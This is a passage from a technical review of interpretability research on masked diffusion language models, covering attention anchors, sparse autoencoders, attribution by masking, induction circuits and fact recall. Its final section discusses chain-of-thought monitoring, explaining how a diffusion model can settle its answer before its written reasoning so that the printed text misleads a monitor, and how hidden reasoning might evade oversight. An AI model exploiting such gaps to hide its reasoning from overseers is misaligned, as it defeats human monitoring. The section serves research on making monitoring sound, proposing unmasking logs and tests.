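Causal attention favours early positions in this measure because every later position can attend to them. If attention is spread evenly in a four-token text, the first token receives 52% and the last 6% with causal attention, while each token receives 25% with bidirectional attention. This bias can't explain the strong sinks in real models, because in a 1,000-token text evenly spread causal attention would give the first token less than 1%.

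In Llama and Qwen, the single start token received a very large share of the attention across layers. In LLaDA and Dream, the anchor tokens received a smaller share, and their positions changed between layers and denoising steps. Dai and colleagues call this attention floating. In one example, the main first-layer anchor was near position 17 at first, near 34 after step 14, and near 46 after step 26.

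The anchors moved, but they were mostly the same two types of token. Line breaks made up 61% of them and end-of-text tokens 29%, while masks made up only 2%. At least some of the movement may occur because the network attends to line breaks and end-of-text tokens by a fixed rule, and new ones appear as the sampler fills in the answer. Revealing the same tokens in a different order would show whether the anchors' positions depend on the tokens or on the stage of generation.

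Dai and colleagues also split the attention score into the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them. The anchors stood out little in the shallow layers and most in the middle layers, where both length and angle favoured them. After about layer 20, only the angle did. Heads that retrieve relevant words from the context were mostly in the middle and deep layers. The researchers summarise these results as shallow layers handling structure and deep layers handling content, but the structural anchors they measured were clearest in the middle layers.

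They argue that floating attention helps these models use documents supplied with a question. The table shows average scores on five question-answering and fact-completion datasets:

| Model | Without documents | With documents | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 28.9 | 36.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 28.1 | 37.7 | 9.6 |
| Dream | 26.2 | 39.4 | 13.2 |
| LLaDA | 22.5 | 48.2 | 25.7 |

LLaDA's gain is large, but Dream, which also has floating anchors, ends up only 1.7 points above Qwen. Comparing four models that differ in many ways can't show that attention causes the gain. A direct test would block attention to the anchors in one run and to the same number of other tokens in another, then compare the drops in accuracy.

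The two studies' findings on distance also seem to conflict. Dai and colleagues found that moving the relevant document had little effect on the diffusion model's accuracy. Piskorz and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream did worse the further the relevant examples were from the masked answer. The tasks may explain this, since finding one fact in a document is easier than inferring a rule from ten examples. The number of masks may also matter. Appending masks made LLaDA's accuracy more even across positions, but mainly by lowering it everywhere.

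Averaging over heads can also hide what a single head does. If one head in 32 always attends to the same position, it contributes only about 3% to the average there and could easily go unnoticed. Even a high attention weight doesn't show how much the information from that position changes the output, which patching can test.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reconstruct a model's internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers try to interpret each direction, called a feature, by inspecting the tokens that activate it. The training vectors for a left-to-right model come from ordinary text, but those for a diffusion model have to come from text masked at many rates, and researchers must choose whether to take them from masked or visible positions.

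Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of position. They covered six layers each of Dream and LLaDA, with about 16,000 features per layer, and trained matching autoencoders for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. To check accuracy, they replaced the network's vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured the change in the training loss. This usually raises the loss in left-to-right models, but in the shallow layers of both diffusion models it could lower the loss when few features were active.

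A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. A lower loss means that the autoencoder has removed something that was hurting the predictions, so the network no longer behaves as it normally does. The finding is consistent with the distracting effect of masks, though nobody has shown that the two are connected.

The second accuracy measure can mislead at masked positions. Wang and colleagues compute explained variance as

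$$EV = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

where x is the original vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. The denominator includes the average vector as well as the variation around it. Every masked position enters the network with the same mask vector, so the shallow layers probably have a large common part there. If this part accounts for 90% of the average squared length, an autoencoder that returned only the common part would score 0.9 without identifying a single feature. Subtracting the average first would avoid this.

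Unlike in a causal model, features can also drift after a token is final. Wang and colleagues had Dream answer 800 school mathematics problems, one token per step, and found that deep-layer features at finished positions kept changing. They changed more with the two confidence-based orders, which solved 56% and 59% of the problems, than with random order, which solved 8%. Wang and colleagues suggest that feature changes could indicate a good order. With only three orders, two of them similar, the comparison can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the very different texts the model wrote.

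Steering adds a feature's direction to a network's vectors to change its output. Wang and colleagues gave steering an overall score that combines the change in content with fluency. In the deepest layer, Dream's visible-position features scored 0.38 and Qwen2.5's features scored −0.02, but in layer 14, Qwen2.5 scored 0.14 and Dream's best score was 0.11. Dream, the diffusion model, also had the direction added at every position in each of 30 denoising steps, so matching the strength of a single addition doesn't make the total intervention equal.

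Zhou and colleagues vary the strength of steering from step to step. They prove that when a given strength harms quality equally at every step, the best strength is proportional to how sensitive the attribute is at that step. They estimate this sensitivity from the growth of the attribute's features. In MDLM's deepest layer, 71% of the growth in topic features happens in the first eighth of the steps. If the rest is spread evenly, the best schedule moves the topic about twice as far as uniform steering for the same total harm to quality. The proof assumes small interventions and known sensitivities, but the adaptive schedule also gave a better balance of control and quality in their experiments on four models.

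The same study reports that the training loss shapes the features. MDLM and SEDD share an architecture and training data but had almost unrelated features, with an average similarity of 0.08, while MDLM and the much larger Dream reached 0.23. This is surprising if SEDD used masking noise, because its loss then has the same optimum as MDLM's. But networks trained toward the same optimum can still learn different features, and these two also differ in how they turn their output into a prediction. Training a second MDLM from a different random start would show how much similarity to expect between models with the same loss.

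Autoencoders trained on the base version of Dream mostly worked on the instruction-tuned version too. Up to layer 23, inserting either version's autoencoder had nearly the same effect. At layer 27, the base autoencoder did clearly worse, so the deepest layer needs a new autoencoder after fine-tuning.

### Steerling and the case for masks

Masks may be a poor corruption for patching, but Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that masks make it possible to tell which input tokens mattered. The paper presents Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model from Guide Labs whose attention is bidirectional within blocks and causal between them. The model scores within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute.

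The importance of input token i is the drop in the output's logit when that token is removed:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

Removing a token to measure its effect is difficult in a left-to-right model, which has no symbol for a missing token. If the analyst substitutes a zero vector or a random word, the input is unlike the model's training data, and the output may reveal little about the original token. A masked diffusion model is trained on inputs with missing tokens, so the analyst can remove a token by masking it.

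Steerling's language-modelling loss averages the cross-entropy over the masked positions. If the masking rate is uniform, every number of masks from 0 to L is equally likely, and this loss is exactly the any-order loss divided by L + 1. The network is therefore still computing a conditional it was trained to learn when we mask a token. In "hot tea", masking "tea" lowers the probability of "hot" from 0.8 to 0.5, so "tea" contributed log 0.8 − log 0.5 = 0.470 nats. Log probabilities are safer than raw logits here because adding the same constant to every logit changes $\alpha_i$ but not the prediction.

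Steerling also passes each prediction through a layer of concepts, about 33,000 of which have human-readable labels. Each logit is an exact sum of contributions from labelled concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder, though the labels themselves may be inaccurate. The concept layer doesn't depend on masks, since the team also built left-to-right models with it.

Madsen and colleagues consider an explanation faithful only if training covered the altered inputs (validity) and the scores predict the effect of altering the input (agreement). Masked training only partly supports validity. It masks a whole text at a single rate, so it rarely produces the usual input for attribution, a nearly intact prompt followed by a fully masked answer. Fine-tuning on prompts and answers can supply such inputs, but extra masks still interfered with LLaDA's instruction-tuned version. Steerling's attention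 pattern at least stops masks in later blocks from affecting the current one.

The scores of individual tokens may not add up to the effect of masking them together when two words carry the same information. Suppose a prompt contains both "hot" and "steaming", and either one is enough to give "tea" a probability of 0.8. Masking either word alone changes nothing, so each scores zero, but masking both lowers the probability to 0.5. Checking for this requires masking groups of tokens and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the individual scores.

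Another test checks whether a mask really stands for missing information. In a consistent model, the prediction with a token masked equals the average prediction over all the words that could fill it, weighted by their probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \text{rest}) = \sum_w P(w \mid \text{rest})\, P(y \mid w, \text{rest})$$

For "hot" with the second word masked, the right side is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which matches the left side. The faulty network that gives "hot" a probability of 0.4 before "tea" has 0.5 on the left and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 on the right. With a real vocabulary, one can sample a few dozen words from the network's prediction instead of summing over all of them. A large gap between the two sides means the importance score includes an effect of the mask symbol itself or a conflict between the network's conditionals.

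## Testing whether known circuits carry over

A circuit is a set of connected model components that carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers have traced several circuits in left-to-right models, and patching and ablation can show whether masked diffusion models have them too. Testing is necessary because the equality of the training losses concerns only the probabilities a network produces, and different computations can produce the same probabilities.

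### Equal conditionals, different computations

Suppose two networks both give every conditional probability in the toy language exactly. The first stores each conditional as a separate entry. The second stores the four joint probabilities and computes the conditionals by division, so P(hot given tea) is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1). Their outputs are identical, but we can tell them apart by changing a stored value. If we lower the second network's entry for "hot tea" from 0.4 to 0.1, both P(hot given tea) and P(tea given hot) fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If we lower the first network's entry for P(hot given tea) to 0.5, P(tea given hot) stays at 0.8.

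*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks that give the same output probabilities for every input, although the input reaches the output through all the other units in one network and along a single path in the other. Trained networks differ in similar ways. Thirty small recurrent networks learned to track whether a binary sequence had an odd number of ones so far, all with 100% accuracy. Ten of them needed two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

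The same study tested language models on indirect object identification, such as completing "John gave a toy to" with "Mary". At the stricter of two thresholds, some models of GPT-2's size needed two attention heads to carry the answer and others needed three, although the models differed only in their random seed. A difference between a left-to-right model and a diffusion model therefore means little unless it is larger than the difference between two training runs of the same model.

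*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) listed every candidate explanation for networks small enough to allow it and found that, even within one network, several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that drawing the input words from a different frequency band can also change which circuit a discovery method returns, although the task and the underlying computation stay the same.

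### Induction in left-to-right models

Induction means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, which a model should continue with C.

An attention head finds relevant positions by matching vectors. The position that needs information has a query, the positions it can attend to have keys, and the head takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match the query. In a two-layer model, induction takes two heads:

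1. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about each token to the vector at the next position. The vector at C then also indicates that B came before it.
2. An induction head in the second layer uses the second B to form a query for positions that follow a B. This query matches the key at C, and the head raises the probability of C as the next token.

A masked diffusion model can't use this circuit unchanged, because it makes its prediction at a masked position, where the starting vector is the same for every mask. The query has to be built from information about the neighbouring tokens, which an earlier layer must first bring in.

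### Matched models on repeated text

In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) trained small attention-only transformers with one, two or three layers. They trained one version with causal attention to predict the next token and another with bidirectional attention and a masked diffusion loss. Both versions used the same text, model size and training settings, with three random seeds at each depth.

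Their diffusion loss weights masking levels differently from the any-order loss. They drew masking rates from a cosine schedule and averaged over the masked positions, which gives texts with 10% of their tokens masked more than twice the weight of texts with 90% masked. But every masking level has a positive weight, so the ideal predictions are the same clean-data conditionals.

Each test text consisted of 256 random tokens followed by an exact copy, so the model couldn't use grammar or meaning to predict tokens. The score was the increase in the log probability of the correct token compared with a text without repetition. In the forward test, the model predicted a token in the second copy, so the answer appeared earlier in the text. In the reverse test, it predicted a token in the first copy, so the answer appeared later.

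One-layer models scored close to zero. The deeper models learned induction abruptly, after roughly 8,000 to 24,000 of the 250,000 training steps, and the diffusion models learned it earlier. The two-layer diffusion models ended with scores of 4.13 nats forward and 4.07 in reverse, a difference well within the variation between seeds. The reverse test doesn't apply to left-to-right models, because their predictions can't depend on the later copy.

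The circuit is real but weak in these models. A gain of 4.13 nats makes the correct token about 62 times as likely, which is still far from reliable copying. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and without the repetition no model can predict random tokens better than chance. If the test tokens came from the whole vocabulary, the correct token typically had a probability of at most about 1 in 800 even with the repetition.

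Catruna and Radoi then varied which tokens were visible within four places of the gap. They kept the total number of masks constant by adding masks far away. These are the scores at two layers:

| Model | Visible near the gap | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | Left side | 3.46 |
| Masked diffusion | Left side | 2.23 |
| Masked diffusion | Both sides | 4.39 |

The diffusion model did better than the left-to-right model only when it could use both sides. Its score was then close to the sum of its two one-sided scores, as we would expect if each side adds its own evidence for the answer. With only the left side visible, it did clearly worse than the left-to-right model. This may be because it has to learn far more conditionals with a network of the same size, but its attention pattern is also different.

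### The two-pathway circuit

In the diffusion models, the first layer has both a previous-token head and a next-token head. At both the gap and the answer's position in the other copy, these heads bring in the tokens on the left and right, which are the same in both places. Four or five induction heads in the second layer then match the two positions by their neighbours and copy the answer into the gap.

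To test this account, Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over texts without repetition. They used versions of the models without normalisation layers, which makes the weights easier to interpret. The two-layer versions started with forward scores of 3.5 to 3.9 nats. Replacing the previous-token head's output lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and replacing the next-token head's output lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. The other first-layer heads mattered much less. In some models, the two drops add up to more than the whole score, because both heads feed the same copying step.

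The researchers also tested what happens when the two pathways support different answers. For example, the gap is in "X _ Y", and the text contains "X A Q" and "J B Y" elsewhere, so the left neighbour supports A and the right neighbour supports B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probability, with a difference in log probability between −0.01 and 0.32. When both sides supported A, the difference was 2.1 to 2.8. Removing the previous-token head moved the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head moved it towards A.

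The weights fit these results. For every induction head, the largest part of the match between gap and answer came from one first-layer head that supplied both the query and the key. This part contributed 2.7 to 8.3 logits, and no other part contributed more than 2.4. In the standard left-to-right circuit, by contrast, the previous-token head supplies mainly the key.

The two-head account is slightly too simple, because weaker heads also bring in tokens from two positions away. The score was 0.03 nats with no matching neighbours, 2.28 with one on each side and 4.29 with two on each side. Longer matches added almost nothing.

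Part of the known circuit therefore carries over. Both kinds of model match contexts and copy the answer, and both need at least two layers to do this. But someone looking only for the left-to-right version in a diffusion model would miss the pathway that uses later text and misread how the query forms. Catruna and Radoi caution that they studied small models on random tokens, so the same circuit may not explain how large diffusion models learn from examples in a prompt.

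### An implicit timestep

Catruna and Radoi also found that the networks compute how much of the text is masked. They trained a linear probe, which predicts a quantity from a weighted sum of a vector's entries, to estimate the masked fraction from the vector at a single position. The probe failed on the input vectors, but after the first attention layer it explained 82% to 91% of the variance at both masked and visible positions. *DiffusionBERT* (2022) had pointed out that a network can infer the timestep by counting masks, and these networks seem to do so without any training signal for it.

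To test whether this affects predictions, the researchers kept the tokens around one gap fixed and masked more tokens far away. The entropy of the prediction at the gap rose by 0.29 to 0.45 nats. Lost information could also explain this rise, because masking distant tokens hides what they say about the gap. For example, in the toy language, masking "tea" raises the entropy of even an exact prediction for the first word from 0.500 to 0.693 nats.

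Patching is better evidence because it leaves the input unchanged. One direction in the network's vectors represents the masked fraction. Catruna and Radoi copied the value along this direction from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one, only at the gap. On average, this reproduced about 40% of the entropy difference between the two runs, ranging from 13% to 88% across six models. A random change of the same size had little effect. Later layers can recompute the fraction from the other positions, so we should expect a partial effect.

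This is consistent with the proof that the best predictions need no time input, because the proof doesn't limit what a network computes from its input, including the number of masks. The count is probably a useful shortcut for estimating how uncertain a prediction should be, since accurate predictions are usually less certain when little of the text is visible.

The shortcut causes errors when the count changes a prediction more than the missing tokens justify. This could explain why appending masks lowered LLaDA's accuracy in tests by Piskorz and colleagues, even though all the relevant examples stayed visible. To test this, one could append masks to a prompt and patch LLaDA's activation along the masked-fraction direction back to its value before the masks were added. If accuracy recovered, the count would be the cause of the drop.

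Induction hardly depended on the fraction of tokens masked. With two tokens visible on each side of the gap, the two-layer score rose from 4.31 to 4.71 nats as the masking rate increased to 90%. When the nearby tokens were masked instead, the score fell to about 0.5 nats.

### Circuits after conversion

Kong and colleagues compared Dream and DiffuLLaMA with the left-to-right models they were converted from, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2, on four tasks. Two of them, indirect object identification and naming a year later than a given one, can be solved using only the text before the answer. In the arithmetic game Countdown and in filling in a missing phrase, the answer also has to fit the text after it.

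They treat the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers. An edge carries the output of one node into the input of a later one. Edge attribution uses gradients to estimate what patching each edge would do:

$$a_{u \to v} \approx (\tilde{z}_u - z_u) \cdot \bar{g}_v$$

Here $z_u$ and $\tilde{z}_u$ are the outputs of node u on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient $\bar{g}_v$ measures how strongly the answer's score responds to the input of node v, averaged over several points between the two prompts. An edge from u to v scores highly if the output of u changes a lot between the prompts and the answer's score is sensitive to that change.

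The overlap between two models' sets of 1,000 top edges is the number of edges in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so an overlap of 0.193 means 324 shared edges. The centre of gravity is the average layer of the circuit, weighted by attribution:

$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l\, A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

where $A_l$ is the total attribution in layer l. If layer 2 had an attribution of 3 and layer 10 had 1, the centre of gravity would be layer 4.

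| Task | Pair | Overlap | Shared edges | Centre before conversion | Centre after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Qwen2.5, Dream | .193 | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Indirect object | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | .088 | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Later year | Qwen2.5, Dream | .290 | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Later year | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | .054 | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5, Dream | .008 | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
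| Countdown | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | .032 | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
| Missing phrase | Qwen2.5, Dream | .225 | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA-2, DiffuLLaMA | .018 | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves old circuits where the preceding text is enough to solve the task, and reorganises them where the answer must satisfy constraints from the whole text. Dream shares 324 of Qwen2.5's top edges on the indirect object task but only 16 on Countdown, where its circuit also sits about 12 layers earlier.

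The other rows fit less well. In the Qwen2.5 pair, the missing-phrase task has a higher overlap than the indirect object task, although it supposedly required more reorganisation. The researchers also compared the 100 most important nodes in each model. The overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream was almost the same on the indirect object task (.105) and Countdown (.093).

The depth shift on the missing-phrase task is also doubtful. Dream's centre is 3.8 in the main result, which uses three denoising steps, but a separate check on the number of steps gave 10.57 with two steps and 10.65 with four. If the centre is near those higher values, the shift would be about three layers, similar to the one on the later-year task, and Countdown would be the only task showing a large shift in this pair.

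The overlap figures are also hard to reconcile with the paper's lists of each model's top 30 edges. On Countdown, the lists for Qwen2.5 and Dream share 12 edges, but the reported overlap for sets of 50 edges or more never exceeds .041, which allows about four shared edges out of 50. On the indirect object task, the same two models' lists share only three. The LLaMA-2 pair's lists share 3 edges on Countdown and 20 on the indirect object task, which agrees with the paper's conclusion. The lists may use a different ranking, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the .008 figure is weak evidence that Dream solves Countdown in a new way.

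Two ablations support the importance of the edges and nodes that the method found:

- On the indirect object task, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, while removing as many random edges that the models don't share left it at 92.4%. The shared edges probably also had higher scores, so a stricter control would remove unshared edges with equally high scores.
- On Countdown, removing selected parts of layers 2 to 8 in the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, compared with 89.4% for the controls. Dream solves only 47.7% of the full Countdown set, so the starting figure must come from a different set of problems or a different way of scoring. Without the same ablation in Qwen2.5, we also can't tell whether early layers matter more after conversion.

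Kong and colleagues use 1,000 edges as a common size for comparing models and don't claim that these edges form a complete circuit. The depth pattern held for sets of 50 to 1,000 edges, but the specific edges the models shared varied.

They also analysed only problems that both models in a pair had solved. That was 86% of the indirect object set for Qwen2.5 and Dream, but only 20% of the Countdown set. Dream solved more than twice as many Countdown problems as the two solved in common, so the analysis leaves out the problems that only Dream solved, which were most of its successes. If conversion gave Dream a new method for harder problems, this sample would be the least likely to show it.

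Conversion simultaneously changed the loss, the training data, the way the model produces answers and the course of training, so the researchers attribute the differences to the conversion as a whole.

### Recalling facts

Two newer studies trace how diffusion models recall facts. Earlier work on left-to-right models located recall in the early and middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject, such as "Messi" in "Lionel Messi plays for". In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) compared LLaMA-3 with LLaDA and Qwen2.5 with Dream. They disrupted the subject with random noise, restored parts of the network and measured how much of the correct answer's probability came back.

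The effect appeared in the same place in all four models. In the diffusion models it was weaker and more spread out, even on facts where the paired models assigned the answer similar probabilities.

By changing weights at the shared location, Park and Jo could also replace "FC Barcelona" with another team. Edits with one-token answers worked in both kinds of model, but those with longer answers failed much more often in the diffusion models. The method had optimised the edit only with the whole answer masked, whereas during generation the model might fill in "Inter" first and then have to predict "Miami" from a partly filled answer. Adding partly filled answers to the optimisation recovered much of the lost performance.

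Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, argue that causal models and LLaDA perform different computations at the shared location. With causal attention, the vector at "Messi" can't include information from "plays for", which comes later, so it collects general facts about Messi, and the model selects the team at a later position. In LLaDA, the first attention layer adds information from "plays for" to the vector at "Messi", and the next layers use the combination to look up the fact.

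The evidence comes from masking the subject and restoring parts of the network at its position. Restoring the first attention layer alone recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the next eight feed-forward layers alone recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%. When the subject could attend only to the words of the relation in that first layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. Dream showed a similar pattern, as did LLaDA when the roles were swapped so that the team was visible and the player was masked.

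The claimed difference from left-to-right models is based on earlier research and depends on word order. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the subject, so causal attention also lets "France" attend to "capital". Running the same attention test on Qwen2.5 with prompts of this form would show whether combining the subject and relation early is specific to diffusion models or happens wherever attention allows it.

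Guo and colleagues also report that edits designed for forward questions don't change LLaDA's answers to reverse questions. They had to make a separate edit for each direction, which raised accuracy on reverse questions from 22.4% to 63.2%. LLaDA resembles the first of the two toy networks in this way, since that network stores P(hot given tea) and P(tea given hot) as separate entries. Separate storage would also make it easy for a network to assign the same text different probabilities in different orders.

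### The missing comparison

Catruna and Radoi kept the architecture, text and training settings fixed, so the differences they found between models come from the loss and the attention pattern together. Kong and colleagues compared models with the same starting weights, so the differences they found come from everything that the conversion changed. In both studies, every model with any-order training also has bidirectional attention, so neither study can isolate the effect of generation order.

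Two more networks of Catruna and Radoi's size would separate the factors. These are the two-layer scores with only the left side visible:

| Training order | Causal attention | Bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|
| Reading order | 3.46 nats | Missing |
| Random order | Missing | 2.23 nats |

The causal network with random order could work like σ-GPT. The bidirectional network with reading order would receive the text so far, followed by a mask, and predict the masked token.

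Some results are predictable from which tokens each network can access. A network that predicts in reading order cannot access tokens to the right of the target, so a next-token head would be useless to it. Such a head should appear with random order, even under causal attention. A query built from neighbouring tokens should appear in both new networks, because neither is guaranteed to predict the target from the position just before it.

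The score with left context is the most informative measurement because it can't be predicted this way. If the causal network with random order scored near 2.23 and the bidirectional one with reading order scored near 3.46, the weaker one-sided induction would be a result of learning many orders. The opposite result would point to the attention pattern. Each network would need to be trained with several seeds, since the seed alone can change a circuit.

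For converted models, a simpler first control would be to continue training Qwen2.5 on Dream's data with its original next-token loss, then measure how many of its top 1,000 edges remain. If the overlap on Countdown fell nearly as low as it did for Dream, further training would explain the change without diffusion. Park and Jo's extra tests include GPT-2 medium and its converted version, DiffuGPT, which at about 355 million parameters are small enough to make this control practical.

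## Monitoring a model that does not write in reading order

Tracing circuits is slow, so developers often rely on a language model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to oversee it. The architecture of left-to-right models gives a reason to expect that long calculations will leave traces there. Much of this argument also applies to masked diffusion models, but their traces appear in the order in which the sampler filled the tokens, and the finished text doesn't show that order.

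### Why written reasoning can be monitored

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. It gives two reasons why this can work. Models can't complete some hard tasks without writing out intermediate steps (necessity), and they often write out their reasoning even when they don't have to (propensity). Propensity is the weaker basis for monitoring because further training could remove it.

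The need to write tokens during long computations follows from how a transformer passes information. Within one run of the network, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Later runs can reuse stored keys and values from earlier positions, but those stored at layer 10 can affect only layer 10 and above. Information can return from the top layer to the bottom only through a sampled token, which the network receives as new input. In a network with 30 layers, any chain of more than 30 dependent layer computations must therefore pass through at least one written token.

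This shows that some information must pass through the tokens, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues expect it to be understandable by default, because pretraining on human text teaches a model to use words much as people do. They also warn that the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating reasoning stays inside the network.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, quantify the argument using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest computation a model can perform without an interpretable intermediate step. This length depends on what counts as interpretable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose that sampled tokens count as interpretable if the model learned their meaning from human-understandable material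 and nobody has since modified the model to use them for a different kind of data. Internal vectors passed directly back to the network don't count, and neither do sums of several token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input.

### The same bottleneck in masked diffusion

Plain masked diffusion models such as LLaDA appear to meet this standard. The program discards the network's internal vectors after each step, so the next step receives only tokens, masks and their positions. The longest hidden computation is therefore a single run of the network, as in a left-to-right model with the same number of layers.

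The bottleneck is tighter in one respect for a masked diffusion model than for a left-to-right model, which also keeps the keys and values of every earlier token. Diffusion samplers that reuse old keys and values lose this advantage, though the longest hidden computation stays the same.

There is less reason, however, to think that a masked diffusion model needs to write out its reasoning before it answers. Any-order training includes predicting an answer while all the reasoning before it is masked, so the model gets direct practice at answering without written reasoning. Left-to-right training doesn't give this practice when the reasoning comes first in the training text, because the network always sees the reasoning before it predicts the answer. Even with this practice, a single run of the network may not be enough for a hard question.

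This ability is easy to measure. We can mask the whole response except for a label such as "Answer:", run the network once and check the answer it predicts. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for evaluations of the dangerous capabilities that models have without a chain of thought, and this test would be one way to run them.

### One text, two logs

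An unmasking log records the step at which the sampler filled in each token. A left-to-right model doesn't need one because its tokens already appear in the order they were generated.

Suppose a masked diffusion model has to work out 3 × 4 + 5 and show its working. It produces six tokens, "12 plus 5 gives 17." Here are two invented logs that end in this same text, with each token's probability when the sampler filled it:

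| Position | Token | Answer-early log | Answer-late log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Step 5 (0.99) | Step 1 (0.93) |
| 2 | plus | Step 3 (0.86) | Step 2 (0.90) |
| 3 | 5 | Step 4 (0.95) | Step 3 (0.96) |
| 4 | gives | Step 3 (0.88) | Step 3 (0.91) |
| 5 | 17 | Step 2 (0.81) | Step 4 (0.98) |
| 6 | . | Step 1 (0.97) | Step 5 (0.99) |

The text suggests that the model multiplied 3 by 4, added 5 and got 17, and the answer-late log is consistent with this. But in the answer-early log, the sampler filled in "17" when only the question and a full stop were visible. The written "12" appeared three steps later, so it can't have contributed to the answer. By then the network had "plus 5 gives 17" in its input and could have found 12 by subtraction, so the 0.99 probability of "12" is no evidence that it multiplied.

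In the answer-early log, the sampler filled "plus" and "gives" in step 3, so neither word can have influenced the other. Such parallel unmasking weakens the argument for monitoring. If the sampler had filled "12" and "17" in the same step, the answer would have come from the text visible before that step, even if the two numbers fit together.

The log doesn't show what happened inside the network. The model may have computed 12 internally before it wrote "17" in the answer-early run, and it may have ignored the visible "12" in the answer-late run. To test the second possibility, we can change "12" to "13" in the partly filled text and rerun the step that produced the answer. The answer depends on the written number if it changes to 18.

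### What to record

A log must record the step, position, token and probability of every fill. If the sampler remasks tokens, the log must also record each removed token and the step of its removal, because otherwise readers can't tell when a token became final. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) calls a token committed once it is visible and will not be masked again.

The record should also include the prompt, the response length and the sampler settings. An analyst can then reconstruct the network's input at every step of a plain masked diffusion model and rerun any step. The length matters because extra masks alone can change LLaDA's answers. Without remasking, a 512-token response needs only 512 entries, so the log is small.

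It also helps to save the most probable tokens at answer positions that are still masked. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fills in the labels that separate reasoning from answer before generation starts, which fixes the answer's position and makes its probabilities available at every step. A monitor could use them to detect when one answer is already the most probable, before the sampler fills it in.

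### How early answers settle

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, measured these predictions in LLaDA 8B on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. They recorded when the network's most probable tokens first matched the correct answer, even if the sampler hadn't filled those positions yet:

| Sampling order | "Answer:" label added | Correct in first quarter of steps | Correct in first half of steps |
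|---|---|---|---|
| By confidence | No | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| By confidence | Yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | No | 88.5% | 97.2% |

These percentages include only questions that the model eventually got right. The block size was also 32 tokens for confidence-based order and 256 for random order, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of order. With random order, the model may solve mostly easy questions, since Dream solved very few problems that way in the autoencoder study.

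Li and colleagues' method, Prophet, uses early answers to save time. It tracks the gap between the two leading candidates at the answer positions and, once the gap is large enough, fills all remaining masks in one step. This cuts the number of steps by a factor of up to 3.4, but it makes monitoring harder because any reasoning still masked appears all at once, after the answer has settled.

Yeom and colleagues used a stricter measure, the step at which the answer commits, or becomes permanent. They call a response answer-first if its answer commits before the median token of the reasoning above it. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 73.9% of LLaDA 8B's 512-token responses were answer-first. The answer typically committed 23% of the way through generation, and the median reasoning token 50%.

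On GSM8K, 15.9% of responses were answer-first. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which is meant to encourage reasoning, raised this to 24.5% and made the printed order a less reliable guide to the order in which the model wrote.

Whether a model commits to its answer before its reasoning depends heavily on the set-up. When Yeom and colleagues increased the response length on MATH-500 from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the typical share of LLaDA's reasoning that was committed after the answer fell from 77% to 2%. For Dream, that share was at most 2% at every length they tried. But when they gave Dream multiple-choice questions with a one-token slot for the answer, it typically committed to an answer within the first 1% of steps.

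The choice of sampler can prevent answer-first responses. LLaDA 8B produced none on MATH-500 when the sampler worked in blocks of 32 tokens, or when it could fill only positions within 16 places of the leftmost mask. Blocks limit how far the order in the log can differ from the order of the text, because the sampler fills reasoning in an earlier block before an answer in a later one. A short response may still fit inside a single block, where the sampler could fill the answer first.

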